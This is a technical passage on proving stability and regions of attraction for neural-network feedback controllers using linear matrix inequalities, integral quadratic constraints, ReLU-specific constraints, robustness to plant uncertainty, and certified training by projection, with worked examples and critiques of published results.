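For two neurons with sector weights λ₁ and λ₂ and a slope weight γ, Q has rows (λ₁ + γ, −γ) and (−γ, λ₂ + γ). In general, Q must be doubly hyperdominant, meaning its off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and every row and column has a non-negative sum. (The paper's notation section has the off-diagonal sign reversed.) Slope restriction allows these negative off-diagonal entries, whereas the sector condition alone required a diagonal Λ.

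Q need not be symmetric. No larger family of multipliers of this form is valid for every slope-restricted function through the origin. In the LMI, CᵀQᵀ replaces CᵀΛ, and Q + Qᵀ replaces 2Λ.

*Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* (Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues, 2021) points out that this step fails for most networks with biases. Once we measure inputs and outputs from the equilibrium, two tanh neurons with different equilibrium inputs no longer have the same activation function. If one neuron's equilibrium input is 0 and the other's is 2, raising both inputs by 1 raises the first output by 0.76 and the second by only 0.03. The constraint would falsely require these changes to be equal, so a proof that used it would be invalid.

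Tighter descriptions can enlarge the certified region considerably when the biases are zero. Pauli and colleagues trained a bias-free tanh network with two layers of 5 neurons to imitate a predictive controller for a linearized pendulum. The certified region was clearly larger when the description linked neurons within each layer or across the whole network, but it hardly changed when the description linked each neuron only to its own past.

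Full-block multipliers can also reduce the conservatism that the S-procedure adds when there are many sector inequalities. They allow any symmetric matrix M for which the quadratic form in (v, w) is non-negative whenever each neuron multiplies its input by some number in its sector. They give the solver more valid inequalities, although they exclude no further functions, and they remain valid with biases. The usual method checks M at every corner of the set of possible multiplications, which means 65,536 matrix conditions for 16 neurons.

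### Constraints that link successive steps

With biases, the second point on the graph has to come from the neuron's own past. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) can express such a link. It passes the neuron inputs v and outputs w through a stable linear filter that starts from zero, and bounds a sum over the filter's output r:

Σ r(k)ᵀ M r(k) ≥ 0, summed from k = 0 to T

A hard IQC holds for every T, while a soft IQC holds only for the infinite sum, and only for signals whose squares have a finite sum. Without a filter, r(k) is (v(k), w(k)), and every quadratic constraint used so far is a hard IQC because a sum of non-negative terms is non-negative.

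The simplest IQC with memory is the off-by-one constraint, which Yin and colleagues apply to each neuron. For slopes between 0 and 1 it reads

Σ w(k)[(v(k) − w(k)) − (v(k−1) − w(k−1))] ≥ 0

with v(−1) = w(−1) = 0. To see why it holds, write g = v − w. Both w and g never decrease as v increases. Each term of the sum is therefore at least as large as the integral of w with respect to g between the two successive inputs. These integrals join end to end, and their total is the integral from zero to the latest input, which cannot be negative because w and v have the same sign.

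Individual terms in the sum can be negative. If a tanh neuron receives 2 and then 1, the terms are about 1.00 and −0.61, so the running sum stays positive. A neuron that instead outputs 0 and then 1 for these inputs also satisfies the sector condition at both steps, but its running sum is −2.

On a limited input range, the slopes have tighter lower and upper bounds, m and L, and the term becomes (w(k) − m v(k)) times the change in L v − w since the previous step. For tanh on inputs within ±0.6, m is about 0.71 and L is 1.

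### A loop that needs the extra constraint

Consider a plant that moves to the commanded position after one step, with a controller that has one neuron:

x⁺ = ξ, ξ⁺ = tanh(−c(x + ξ))

The linearized loop is stable for gains c between 0 and 1. By the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma, the LMI has a solution exactly when a certain expression is positive at every frequency ω. With the sector alone, that expression is

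1 + c(cos ω + cos 2ω)

The smallest value of cos ω + cos 2ω is −9/8, so the sector certifies the loop only for c below 8/9 ≈ 0.889. At c = 0.95 the solver reports failure.

Adding the off-by-one constraint with weight η to the sector with weight λ changes the expression to

λ(1 + c(cos ω + cos 2ω)) + η(1 − cos ω)(1 + 4c cos ω + 4c cos²ω)

For c between 0 and 1, the last bracket is positive at every frequency, so the second term vanishes only at ω = 0. There the first term equals λ(1 + 2c), and a small λ makes the sum positive everywhere. Together, the two constraints prove global convergence for every c below 1, which is the true limit. With c = 0.95, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.9, the expression never drops below about 0.07.

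### What changes in the Lyapunov proof

The filter needs one extra state per neuron to store v(k−1) − w(k−1). The Lyapunov function includes these states along with x and ξ, so P grows. Unlike the controller's hidden state, they exist only in the proof and can always start at zero.

Summing the Lyapunov inequality from step 0 to step T gives

V(T+1) + Σ r(k)ᵀ M r(k) ≤ V(0)

With a hard IQC, the sum is non-negative, so V never exceeds its starting value and the neuron inputs stay in the range where the local bounds hold. A soft IQC allows the sum to be negative for a while, so V could exceed its starting value. Soft IQCs can still be used in a stability proof, but only with further arguments.

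Because single terms can be negative, V may now rise at some steps, which changes what the certified region guarantees. This region is the slice of the ellipsoid where the filter states are zero. The loop converges from every state in the slice, but the trajectory may leave it on the way to the equilibrium because the filter states do not stay at zero. The trajectory does stay inside the larger projection of the full ellipsoid onto the space of joint states, so an obstacle check has to use that projection.

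### The vehicle experiment

Yin and colleagues tested the off-by-one constraint on a car travelling at 28 m/s. The four plant states are the distance to the lane edge, the heading error and the rates of change of both. The controller has no memory and consists of two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The steering angle saturates at 30 degrees, and the analysis allows for a bounded error in the steering actuator.

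| | Sector only | Sector and off-by-one |
|---|---|---|
| trace(P), inputs within ±0.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| det(P⁻¹), inputs within ±0.6 | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest feasible input bound | 0.67 | 1.4 |

Here P is the block for the plant states. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of det(P⁻¹), so it grows by a factor of about 1.85. In four dimensions, this is an average increase of about 17% in each direction, which is useful but modest.

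The larger input bound may matter more. Tanh is 13% below the line w = v at an input of 0.67 and 37% below it at 1.4, so the certificate can cover first-layer neurons that are noticeably nonlinear. The first layer in the pendulum certificate was almost linear.

### Longer filters

The off-by-one constraint is the simplest member of the Zames–Falb family. According to *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators* (2020), O'Shea introduced these multipliers and Zames and Falb formalised them. The same paper calls them the most general known class of time-invariant multipliers for monotone functions without memory. For one neuron with slopes between 0 and 1, and again with g = v − w, a filter that stores N past steps gives

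Σ [m₀ w(k)g(k) − Σⱼ (mⱼ w(k)g(k−j) + m₋ⱼ w(k−j)g(k))] ≥ 0

where j runs from 1 to N, the weights mⱼ and m₋ⱼ are non-negative, and m₀ is at least as large as their total. Setting N = 1, m₀ = m₁ and m₋₁ = 0 recovers the off-by-one constraint. If the activation function is odd, as tanh is around zero, the weights may have either sign provided that m₀ is at least the sum of their absolute values.

Multipliers that also use the weights m₋ⱼ are acausal. Pauli and colleagues wrote these multipliers as a hard IQC so that they could be used in the regional proof. They then reran the vehicle example, searching for the best input bound instead of fixing it at 0.6.

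| Constraints on the neurons | Smallest trace(P) | Largest feasible input bound | Unknowns | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | 3.842 | 0.67 | 98 | 0.88 |
| Sector and off-by-one | 2.726 | 1.47 | 2,754 | 124 |
| Sector and acausal, one step | 2.696 | 1.51 | 9,442 | 2,095 |

The off-by-one constraint lowers the trace by 29% but makes the program about 140 times slower. Adding the acausal part lowers the trace by another 1% and makes the program a further 17 times slower, so there was little reason to go beyond the off-by-one constraint on this vehicle.

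In other loops a longer filter may help. *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* (2018) shows that finite filters do as well as infinitely long ones if their length is unrestricted, but this result doesn't give a length at which to stop searching. Heath and Carrasco, in *Phase limitations of multipliers for nonlinearities with monotone bounds*, derive conditions under which no suitable multiplier exists for a given linear system. They study functions that lie between two monotone ones, and in discrete time a linear program can test their conditions. If the conditions hold, the search can stop without trying longer filters.

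### Constraints special to ReLU

Narrowing the input range, the remedy for tanh, does nothing for a ReLU neuron that rests at zero, because the two halves of its graph lie on the two edges of the sector however small the range. Such neurons need other constraints, and ReLU satisfies three that tanh does not:

- w ≥ 0
- w ≥ v
- w(v − w) = 0

The third replaces the sector inequality with an equation, so its multiplier may be negative as well as positive. It also excludes most of the sector, since the output must now be exactly 0 or exactly v. The first two are linear, but one can multiply them together. For any two neurons k and j,

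w_k w_j ≥ 0, (w_k − v_k)(w_j − v_j) ≥ 0, w_k(w_j − v_j) ≥ 0

Each product can have its own non-negative multiplier, and P stays the same size.

Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number also multiplies its output by the same number, so one can rescale each neuron in the constraints. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that this rescaling adds nothing to the full set of products. Rescaling can help if one uses only the slope constraints.

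These constraints also assume that the neuron rests at zero. If a ReLU neuron rests at an input of 1, its output changes by the same amount as its input, except that the output can't fall by more than 1. The first constraint fails because the change in output can be negative. Such a neuron does benefit from a narrower range, because it is exactly linear while its input stays positive.

In *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022) generalise the products. They stack w − v and w into one vector z, whose entries are never negative, so zᵀQz ≥ 0 for any copositive matrix Q. Copositivity requires this inequality only for vectors without negative entries, which makes it a weaker condition than positive semidefiniteness. Because testing copositivity is hard in general, they restrict Q to the sum of a positive semidefinite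 matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. This restriction excludes no copositive matrices when the network has one or two neurons.

Four tests were applied to a six-neuron network while two of its weights were varied. Each test checks for a bound on the ratio of the network's signal energy to the disturbance energy. Adding copositive multipliers to the Zames–Falb and full-block ones certified more weight combinations. For one combination, a simple test based only on non-negative signals succeeded where the Zames–Falb and full-block multipliers together failed.

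*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes every quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLU neurons satisfies at a single step. For a fixed sign pattern of the inputs, each neuron either outputs 0 or copies its input, so the layer is linear and a candidate constraint becomes a quadratic form in the absolute values of the inputs. The constraint is valid exactly when this form is copositive for every sign pattern.

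Only ReLU and its mirror image, which copies negative inputs and outputs 0 for positive ones, satisfy the complete set of static quadratic constraints. No quadratic constraint can distinguish the two, because a quadratic form has the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w). The analysis may therefore remain somewhat conservative even when it uses every static constraint. The complete set is also impractical for all but small networks, since n neurons have 2ⁿ sign patterns, each with its own copositivity condition.

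### ReLU constraints across time steps

*Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same products across time steps as well as neurons. Its filter stores the last N values of v and w, which allows constraints such as w_k(t) w_j(t−2) ≥ 0. This family of constraints contains the slope-restricted family. Each off-diagonal entry of a doubly hyperdominant multiplier puts a non-positive weight on w_k(v_j − w_j), or equivalently a non-negative weight on w_k(w_j − v_j), which is never negative for ReLU. The diagonal entries multiply w_k(v_k − w_k), which is zero for ReLU. The limits on row and column sums are therefore unnecessary for ReLU, and dropping them enlarges the family.

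The paper's example bounds the induced ℓ₂ gain of a system with two ReLU neurons. This gain is the largest ratio between the root-sum-square of an output and that of the disturbance that causes it, so a smaller upper bound is better.

| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with filter | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU, stacked steps | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
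| Slope-restricted, with filter | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Slope-restricted, stacked steps | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |

The "stacked steps" rows use the method of the earlier paper on ReLU networks, which treats N + 1 consecutive steps as one large step. P keeps its original size, but the multipliers grow and the bounds here are weaker.

The true gain of this system is at least 1, because a single positive pulse on the first disturbance channel passes straight through the first neuron to the output. The bound of 1.136 is therefore at most 14% too high. The slope-restricted bound stops improving at 1.698. Computing times for the ReLU filter rose from 0.46 to 1.34 seconds, but the system has only two neurons, so these times indicate little about larger networks.

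A longer filter can never worsen the best bound, because any solution for N can be extended to N + 1. Vahedi Noori and colleagues extend it by setting the new multipliers and the new entries of P to zero, which gives only a non-strict inequality. Adding a small positive block to P for the new states makes the inequality strict, since those states only store old values for one more step.

### Which constraint to try next

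The sizes for the cart-pole controller, with 20 joint states and 16 neurons, would be as follows. The controller uses tanh, so the ReLU row applies to a ReLU network of the same size.

| Constraint | Multipliers | States in P | Unknowns in P | Neurons must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | 16 | 20 | 210 | stay in the sector |
| Doubly hyperdominant | 256 | 20 | 210 | share one function after the shift to equilibrium |
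| ReLU products, one step | 528 | 20 | 210 | be ReLU and rest at zero |
| Sector and off-by-one | 32 | 36 | 666 | have bounded slopes |
| Acausal Zames–Falb, one step | 48 | 52 | 1,378 | have bounded slopes |

A controller trained without biases can use the second or third row without enlarging P. For a tanh controller with biases, the off-by-one constraint is usually the first to try after the sector constraint, as long as the solver can handle the larger P.

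## Allowing for errors in the plant model

A stability certificate applies to a model of the plant, and no model matches a real plant exactly. A pendulum may be a centimetre longer than its model, and the model may omit the motor's response time. As with the activation functions, one can replace the uncertain part of the model with a constraint that the real plant satisfies, then prove convergence for every system that satisfies the constraint.

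### Splitting off the unknown part

Yin and colleagues write the plant as a known linear part connected to an unknown block Δ. In the notation used here, the loop becomes

ζ⁺ = Aζ + Bw + B_q q, p = C_p ζ, q = Δ(p)

The signal p enters the block, and the block's output q disturbs the known part. Yin and colleagues treat only controllers without memory, but the same step applies to a recurrent controller with ζ in place of x.

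Suppose we know only that the block's output is never more than κ times as large as its input. Then μ(κ²pᵀp − qᵀq) ≥ 0 for any multiplier μ ≥ 0, and the S-procedure adds this term to the stability condition:

```
| AᵀPA − ρ²P + μκ²C_pᵀC_p    AᵀPB + CᵀΛ    AᵀPB_q        |
| BᵀPA + ΛC                  BᵀPB − 2Λ     BᵀPB_q        |
| B_qᵀPA                     B_qᵀPB        B_qᵀPB_q − μI |   ⪯ 0
```

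For fixed κ and ρ, this is still an LMI in P, Λ and μ. The term −μI offsets the effect of q on V, but increasing μ also increases the term μκ²C_pᵀC_p in the upper left block, which makes the condition harder to meet. Several sources of error can each have their own block and multiplier, and the proof then covers the case where all of them are at their worst together.

The two-state loop from earlier shows the effect. Its plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u, and the coefficient 1.2 may be wrong by up to κ in either direction. The block multiplies x by the error, so p = x and

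x⁺ = 0.3x + 0.2ξ + q, ξ⁺ = tanh(0.5x + 0.4ξ)

With P = diag(2.5, 1), λ = 1, μ = 4.7 and ρ = 1, the LMI holds for κ = 0.53. The certificate therefore covers every coefficient from 0.67 to 1.73, even one that changes at each step. The upper limit can't be much higher, because at 1.733 the linearized loop has an eigenvalue of 1.

The wider model also has a slower guaranteed rate. For κ = 0.2, the same P certifies ρ ≈ 0.77 instead of 0.67, so the bound halves about every 2.7 steps instead of every 1.7.

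### Bounds for common errors

The constraint on the block depends on the kind of error. In the table, u is the command, and sums run from step 0 to any later step.

| Error | Input p | Output q | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator saturation | u | u − sat(u) | q((1 − α)p − q) ≥ 0 |
| Neglected dynamics | u | the part of the response that the model omits | Σ(κ²p² − q²) ≥ 0 |
| Delay of up to d steps | u(k) − u(k−1) | delayed command minus u(k) | Σ(d²p² − q²) ≥ 0 |
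| Pendulum's gravity term | θ | θ − sin θ | q(0.087p − q) ≥ 0 for \|θ\| ≤ 0.73 |

For saturation, α is the actuator's limit divided by the largest possible command, the same ratio used earlier for the pendulum's motor. Widening the range of neuron inputs usually raises that command and lowers α, so this bound loosens along with the local sectors.

Neglected dynamics need a constraint summed over time because a block with internal state can keep producing output after its input stops. In the vehicle experiment, Yin and colleagues allow any stable linear block whose gain is at most 0.1 at every frequency. This limit is tight for a slow actuator. A steering motor that closes 95% of the gap to the requested angle within each step satisfies it, with an error gain of about 0.095, but one that closes 90% has a gain of 0.18 and does not. Both regions in that experiment include this error, so comparing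 them does not show how much allowing for it shrinks them.

Yin and colleagues list delay among the errors their method can cover, but they don't derive a bound for it. A plain gain limit, which bounds the error relative to the command, works badly for delay. With a delay of one step, an alternating command arrives with the wrong sign, so the error can be twice as large as the command. But a gain limit of 1 or more also admits q = −u, where the motor does nothing, and no controller can then stabilise an unstable plant. Bounding the error relative to the change in the command avoids this problem, because it allows little error when the command changes slowly. The constraint in the table does this with one extra state to store the last command, and it also holds when the delay varies (if the command was zero before the start). If the delay is constant and known, no bound is necessary, since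 one can model the delay exactly by adding past commands to the plant state.

The last row covers a known function treated as an error, as in the pendulum certificate described earlier. Besides the sector in the table, Yin and colleagues use an off-by-one constraint on the slope of θ − sin θ, which lies between 0 and 0.2548 on the same range. The sector widens quickly with the range. At 90 degrees from the vertical, θ − sin θ is 36% of θ. The ellipsoid must therefore stay within the assumed range of angles, just as it must stay within the assumed range of neuron inputs.

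For the summed constraints, the argument sets ρ = 1, requires a strict inequality and sums over the steps, as with the off-by-one constraint. It also assumes that the block's internal state starts at zero. A steering motor that is still moving when the controller takes over violates this assumption.

### The robust region of attraction

Yin and colleagues define the robust region of attraction as the set of starting states from which the loop converges for every block that the constraint allows. It is therefore no larger than the region of attraction for the worst plant allowed. The LMI, together with the conditions on the neuron inputs, gives an ellipsoid inside this robust region.

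We can calculate the robust region exactly for the scalar loop x⁺ = ax − 0.9 tanh(x), where a is 1.2 plus or minus some error.

| Error in a | Loop converges for every allowed a if \|x\| is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 |
| ±0.05 | 3.59 |
| ±0.1 | 2.98 |
| ±0.2 | 2.19 |
| ±0.4 | 1.29 |

An error of ±0.1, about 8% of the coefficient, shrinks the region by a third. With a = 1.3 the loop diverges from x = 3, so this reduction is not due to conservatism in the analysis. If the error bound allows a to exceed 1.9, even the linearized loop is unstable for some allowed plants, and no region remains. An overly wide error bound can therefore rule out a certificate that would be valid for the real plant.

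### When each matrix entry has an upper and a lower limit

Engineers often know a plant's parameters only as ranges, such as a spring constant within 5% of its nominal value. In *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, Zhang and Xu give each entry of the plant matrices A_G and B_G a lower and an upper limit, then look for one P that works for every matrix within those limits.

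Infinitely many plant matrices lie within the limits, but it is enough to test the corners, where every entry is at one of its limits. The Schur complement rewrites the stability condition in an equivalent form where the plant entries appear only linearly. Any plant matrix within the limits is a weighted average of the corners, so the matrix in its stability condition is the same weighted average of the matrices for the corners. A weighted average of negative definite matrices is negative definite, so a single P that satisfies the condition at every corner satisfies it for every plant within the limits. The same P also works for a plant whose entries change over time within those limits.

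The difficulty is the number of corners. With n plant states and m commands, there are n(n + m) entries and up to 2^(n(n+m)) corners, so a plant with four states and one command can have 1,048,576. Some techniques reduce the number, but it still grows exponentially, and Zhang and Xu note that the exact problem is NP-hard.

They replace the corner test with a single bound on the effect of each uncertain entry. If an entry deviates by f, with |f| ≤ r, its contribution to the quadratic form has the shape 2fab, where a and b are linear in the states and neuron outputs. For any positive weight t,

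2fab ≤ t r²a² + b²/t

The right-hand side no longer contains f, so one inequality covers every deviation. Zhang and Xu give three LMIs based on this idea:

- LMI-I has a separate weight for each entry of a matrix that holds the sizes of the deviations.
- LMI-II replaces those weights with two diagonal matrices, which takes far fewer unknowns.
- LMI-III keeps the separate weights and adds a full symmetric matrix, so that the nominal loop and the uncertainty appear in different inequalities.

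They prove that if one of the three LMIs has a solution, so do the other two, with the same P. All three therefore certify the same ellipsoid, and LMI-II does so with the least computation. For two plant states and 64 neurons, their formulas give 203 unknowns for LMI-I, 137 for LMI-II and 2,549 for LMI-III. The proof also shows that the three corresponding LMIs for linear systems without a neural network are equivalent, which nobody had shown before.

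All three are sufficient conditions for the corner test, so they can fail where it succeeds. This is partly because they multiply the uncertain command matrix by the network's weights in advance and then treat the entries of the product as independent.

Zhang and Xu first tested the LMIs on a pendulum 0.5 m long, give or take 1 cm, with the controller that Yin and colleagues had trained. LMI-II certified an ellipse of area 1.560 in 0.54 seconds, and the corner test certified one of area 1.561 in 2.99 seconds. In their plots, the certified region shrinks as the error in the length grows. They used a linearized pendulum, so the certificate covers an error in the length but not the difference between θ and sin θ.

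Interval matrices limit each entry separately, so they don't capture how the entries vary together. In the pendulum example, a shorter pendulum falls faster but responds more strongly to the motor. The intervals allow the fast fall of a 49 cm pendulum together with the weak motor response of a 51 cm one, although no real pendulum has both.

A second experiment used a row of carts joined by springs and dampers, with 5% uncertainty in each spring constant and damping coefficient. The controllers had two layers of 8 or 16 neurons.

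| | 1 cart | 2 carts | 3 carts | 4 carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for all corners (s) | 0.103 | 2.153 | 673.4 | over 3 hours |
| Time for LMI-I (s) | 0.125 | 0.369 | 2.692 | 6.332 |
| Time for LMI-II (s) | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.169 | 0.320 |
| Time for LMI-III (s) | 0.152 | 0.409 | 3.523 | 7.005 |
| Certified volume, all corners | 0.531 | 288.9 | 2,051 | – |
| Certified volume, LMI-I to III | 0.531 | 288.2 | 2,036 | 22,473 |

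With three carts, LMI-II was about 4,000 times faster than the corner test and lost less than 1% of the volume. But the errors in both experiments are small, and the loss may be greater when the limits are wide.

Zhang and Xu say the method extends to recurrent networks but do not demonstrate it. The corner test carries over if the sensor matrix C_G is known, because the matrix A of the joint loop depends linearly on A_G and B_G. The number of corners then depends only on the size of the plant, so the 16 hidden states of the cart-pole controller would enlarge each matrix but add no corners.

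### Drift from a trusted reference loop

An operator may already trust a conventional controller and want to know how differently the neural one can behave. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) bounds this difference by comparing the uncertain plant under the neural controller π with a linear reference loop under a trusted controller π\*. Both loops start from the same state and receive the same reference signal d, so the difference between their outputs, y − ŷ, starts at zero.

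The difference between the two commands splits into two parts, with x the state of the neural loop and x̂ that of the reference loop:

π(d, x) − π\*(d, x̂) = [π(d, x) − π(d, x̂)] + [π(d, x̂) − π\*(d, x̂)]

The first bracket is the neural controller's reaction to the drift itself. By the mean value theorem, it equals the network's slope at some point between the two states, multiplied by the drift. The second bracket is the training error at the reference state, which they split into a linear part and a bounded remainder. The plant's unknown block and this remainder each get an integral quadratic constraint, and a matrix inequality then yields a number γ such that

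‖y − ŷ‖₂ < γ √(‖d‖₂² + ‖x̂‖₂²)

where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the squared signal integrated over time. A second theorem gives a number σ that bounds the largest deviation at any instant in terms of the same right-hand quantity.

Their first case is a one-joint robot arm controlled by a network with 13 tanh neurons. The unknown block is again θ − sin θ, now for angles up to 90 degrees. They report γ = 0.04009, which would make the integrated deviation about 4% of the combined size of the reference signal and the reference state. But the slopes printed in the paper do not fit this result. With those slopes, the network would push the arm away from rest near zero with about 11.2 units of torque per radian, while gravity pulls it back with only 10. The linearized loop would then be unstable, and no finite γ could exist.

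The second case is a simulated Mars lander with Apollo-style guidance and a network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons. The values of γ are 0.099, 0.199 and 0.158 for the three position coordinates, and between 0.012 and 0.024 for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings, the lander started more than 8 km from the target in one horizontal direction and about 4 km in the other. The final errors were between −170 and 70 m in the first direction and between −460 and 90 m in the second.

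In both cases, Zenati and Aouf draw γ as a band around the reference trajectory and expect the output to stay inside it at every instant. The inequality doesn't support this, because a short spike adds little to an integral. A deviation of a full radian lasting a millisecond contributes only about 0.03. A band that holds at every instant would need σ, which they report for neither case. They also plot one successful and one failed landing and say that the output stayed within the band both times, so even a valid band would not establish a safe landing.

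Zenati and Aouf list further limits. The analysis is in continuous time, leaves out sampling and computing delays, and requires a differentiable network, which excludes ReLU. The arm's network takes its own output as an input, but the analysis treats this as an instantaneous relation, so the method has not been demonstrated for a controller with memory.

### Errors outside the bound

A robust certificate does not cover an error that no block represents. Yin and colleagues assume that every allowed block gives zero output for zero input, so the equilibrium is the same for all of them. An unmodeled constant force, however small, moves the equilibrium and violates this assumption. A steady side wind on a vehicle is one example.

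Timing errors can be worse. Take the scalar loop again, with a certificate that covers every a from 1.1 to 1.3, and suppose that the real plant has a = 1.2 exactly but the command arrives two steps late:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.9 tanh(x(k−2))

Near zero, this loop oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 14% a step. The certificate is still a correct proof about the delay-free model, and the problem would not be visible in the solver's output.

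## Training a recurrent controller together with its certificate

The certificates described so far apply to controllers that are already trained. If the search for P fails, one can try sharper constraints or a smaller region, but sometimes only different weights will help. Several groups have therefore built the certificate into training, but their methods lose some performance or generality, or take more computing time.

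### Why certification after training often fails

Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase a reward, which depends only on the trajectories that occur during training. The trained loop may therefore diverge from other starting states, or it may converge even though the constraints can't prove it. The earlier loop x⁺ = ξ, ξ⁺ = tanh(−c(x + ξ)) converges for every gain c between 0 and 1, but the sector constraint alone certifies it only up to c ≈ 0.889. If training ends at c = 0.95, the search for a certificate fails, although lowering the gain by about 7% would make it succeed. The reward does not favor that change, and a failed search doesn't show which weights to adjust.

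When the weights are also unknown, the condition contains their products with P and Λ, so it is no longer an LMI.

The set of stabilising weights isn't even convex, as Gu and colleagues note for the simple case of linear controllers. Take a plant with two states, x⁺ = 0.5x + u, and two linear controllers u = Kx:

- K₁ with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0)
- K₂ with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0)

Both loops are stable, with all eigenvalues at 0.5. Averaging the two controllers gives a loop with eigenvalues 1.5 and −0.5, which diverges. A convex set that contains only stabilising weights must therefore leave out K₁ or K₂. One can either work with one convex piece of the set of stabilising weights at a time or find other variables in which the stability condition becomes convex.

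### Projecting onto a convex piece

Gu and colleagues take the first approach. They alternate between an ordinary policy-gradient step, which may destroy stability, and a projection, which finds nearby weights that have a certificate. Deriving the LMI for the projection takes three steps.

The first is the loop transformation mentioned earlier, which replaces each neuron's output w by z = 2w − v. For a sector from 0 to 1, this splits the output into a linear half and a remainder, w = v/2 + z/2, with |z| ≤ |v|. The linear half joins the rest of the linear loop. A plain recurrent network, for example, becomes

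ξ⁺ = ½Wξ + ½Uy + ½z

In the wider class that Gu and colleagues use, this step gives products of weight matrices. They train each product as a parameter and recover the original weights afterwards.

With Ã and B̃ for the transformed loop matrices, so that ζ⁺ = Ãζ + B̃z and v = Cζ, the stability condition reads

V(ζ⁺) − ρ²V(ζ) + vᵀΛv − zᵀΛz ≤ 0

The old constraint contained a product of v and w. The new one contains only squares, which the second step can handle. By the Schur complement, the condition is equivalent to

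```
| ρ²P   0    Ãᵀ    Cᵀ  |
| 0     Λ    B̃ᵀ    0   |
| Ã     B̃    P⁻¹   0   |
| C     0    0     Λ⁻¹ |   ⪰ 0
```

The weights now appear linearly, but the matrix contains P, Λ and their inverses. Choosing Q₁ = P⁻¹ and Q₂ = Λ⁻¹ as the unknowns makes the lower blocks linear, but the upper blocks still contain Q₁⁻¹ and Q₂⁻¹.

The third step replaces these inverses with linear expressions built around an earlier guess P̄:

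Q₁⁻¹ ⪰ 2P̄ − P̄Q₁P̄

For single numbers, this means that the curve 1/q lies above its tangent at q = 1/p̄. With p̄ = 2, the tangent is 4 − 4q. Both equal 2 at q = 0.5, but the tangent gives 2.4 instead of 2.5 at q = 0.4, and 0 instead of 1 at q = 1. Putting the smaller expression in the upper left block makes the condition harder to meet, so any solution still proves stability. The same replacement for Λ gives an LMI jointly in Q₁, Q₂ and the weights.

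After each gradient step, the projection computes the solution of this LMI that minimises the squared distance to the new weights plus the squared distances of Q₁ and Q₂ from their previous values. The resulting P and Λ become the guesses for the next round.

If the first projection has a solution, so does every later one. The weights found in one round satisfy the exact condition with their own P and Λ. The next round draws its tangents at this P and Λ, where tangent and curve touch, so the same weights also satisfy the linearised condition. The solver can therefore return the previous controller, though other solutions may lie closer to the new weights. For the first round, Gu and colleagues set Λ to the identity and compute P with an LMI method for linear controllers that Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali published in 1997.

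In the cart-pole task, the controller has 866 adjustable weights. The projection solves for these weights together with Q₁ and Q₂, so it has 1,092 unknowns and a 72 × 72 matrix, compared with 226 unknowns and a 36 × 36 matrix for checking a finished controller. The solver also has to run after every gradient step.

### Results on six tasks

Gu and colleagues compared their method with the same policy gradient without the projection.

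| Task | Plant states | Measurements | Hidden states | Neurons | Without projection, from some starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, linearised | 2 | 1 | 16 | 16 | diverged |
| Pendulum, nonlinear | 2 | 1 | 16 | 16 | diverged |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 | 16 | 16 | diverged |
| Pendubot | 4 | 2 | 16 | 16 | diverged |
| Vehicle | 4 | 2 | 16 | 16 | converged |
| 39-bus power grid | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | diverged |

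The last task uses a standard model of the New England grid with ten generators. The controller measures the generators' phases but not their frequencies, and adjusts the mechanical power supplied to each. Gu and colleagues trained controllers with both methods for up to 1,000 rounds, each with 6,000 time steps of data, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They chose the learning rate that worked best for the unprojected method on the pendulum, so the tuning did not favour their own method.

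With projection, all the trajectories shown converged, and the reward was high after the first few projections. In the cart-pole, vehicle and grid tasks, the reward reached its final level after one projection. Without projection, the reward settled at a lower level in the cart-pole, pendubot and grid tasks and took longer to reach its best level in the other three.

These results don't show how much performance is lost by requiring a certificate, because the uncertified controllers did worse. The certified controllers also had a head start, since the projection uses the plant model and a P from a model-based design, whereas the plain policy gradient learns only from trial and error. When one projection is enough to reach the final reward, most of the improvement probably comes from the model. The comparison doesn't include a linear controller designed from the same model, which would have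 shown how much the network adds.

The certificate also doesn't model the exploration noise that policy-gradient training adds to the commands. For a linear plant and ρ below 1, bounded noise can't make the state diverge, but it can push the state far from equilibrium.

### Choosing unknowns that make the condition convex

A change of variables can avoid linearising around an earlier guess. For a linear controller u = Kx that measures the whole state, the condition (A_G + B_GK)ᵀP(A_G + B_GK) ≺ P contains products of K and P. Using Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ as the unknowns instead, the Schur complement gives

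```
| Q              (A_G Q + B_G Y)ᵀ |
| A_G Q + B_G Y   Q               |   ≻ 0
```

which is linear in Q and Y. The gain is then K = YQ⁻¹. In the two-controller example, P = diag(1, 16) certifies K₁ and P = diag(16, 1) certifies K₂. Averaging their values of Q and Y, instead of K₁ and K₂ themselves, gives a controller with off-diagonal gains of about 0.12. Its loop has eigenvalues 0.62 and 0.38, so it is stable.

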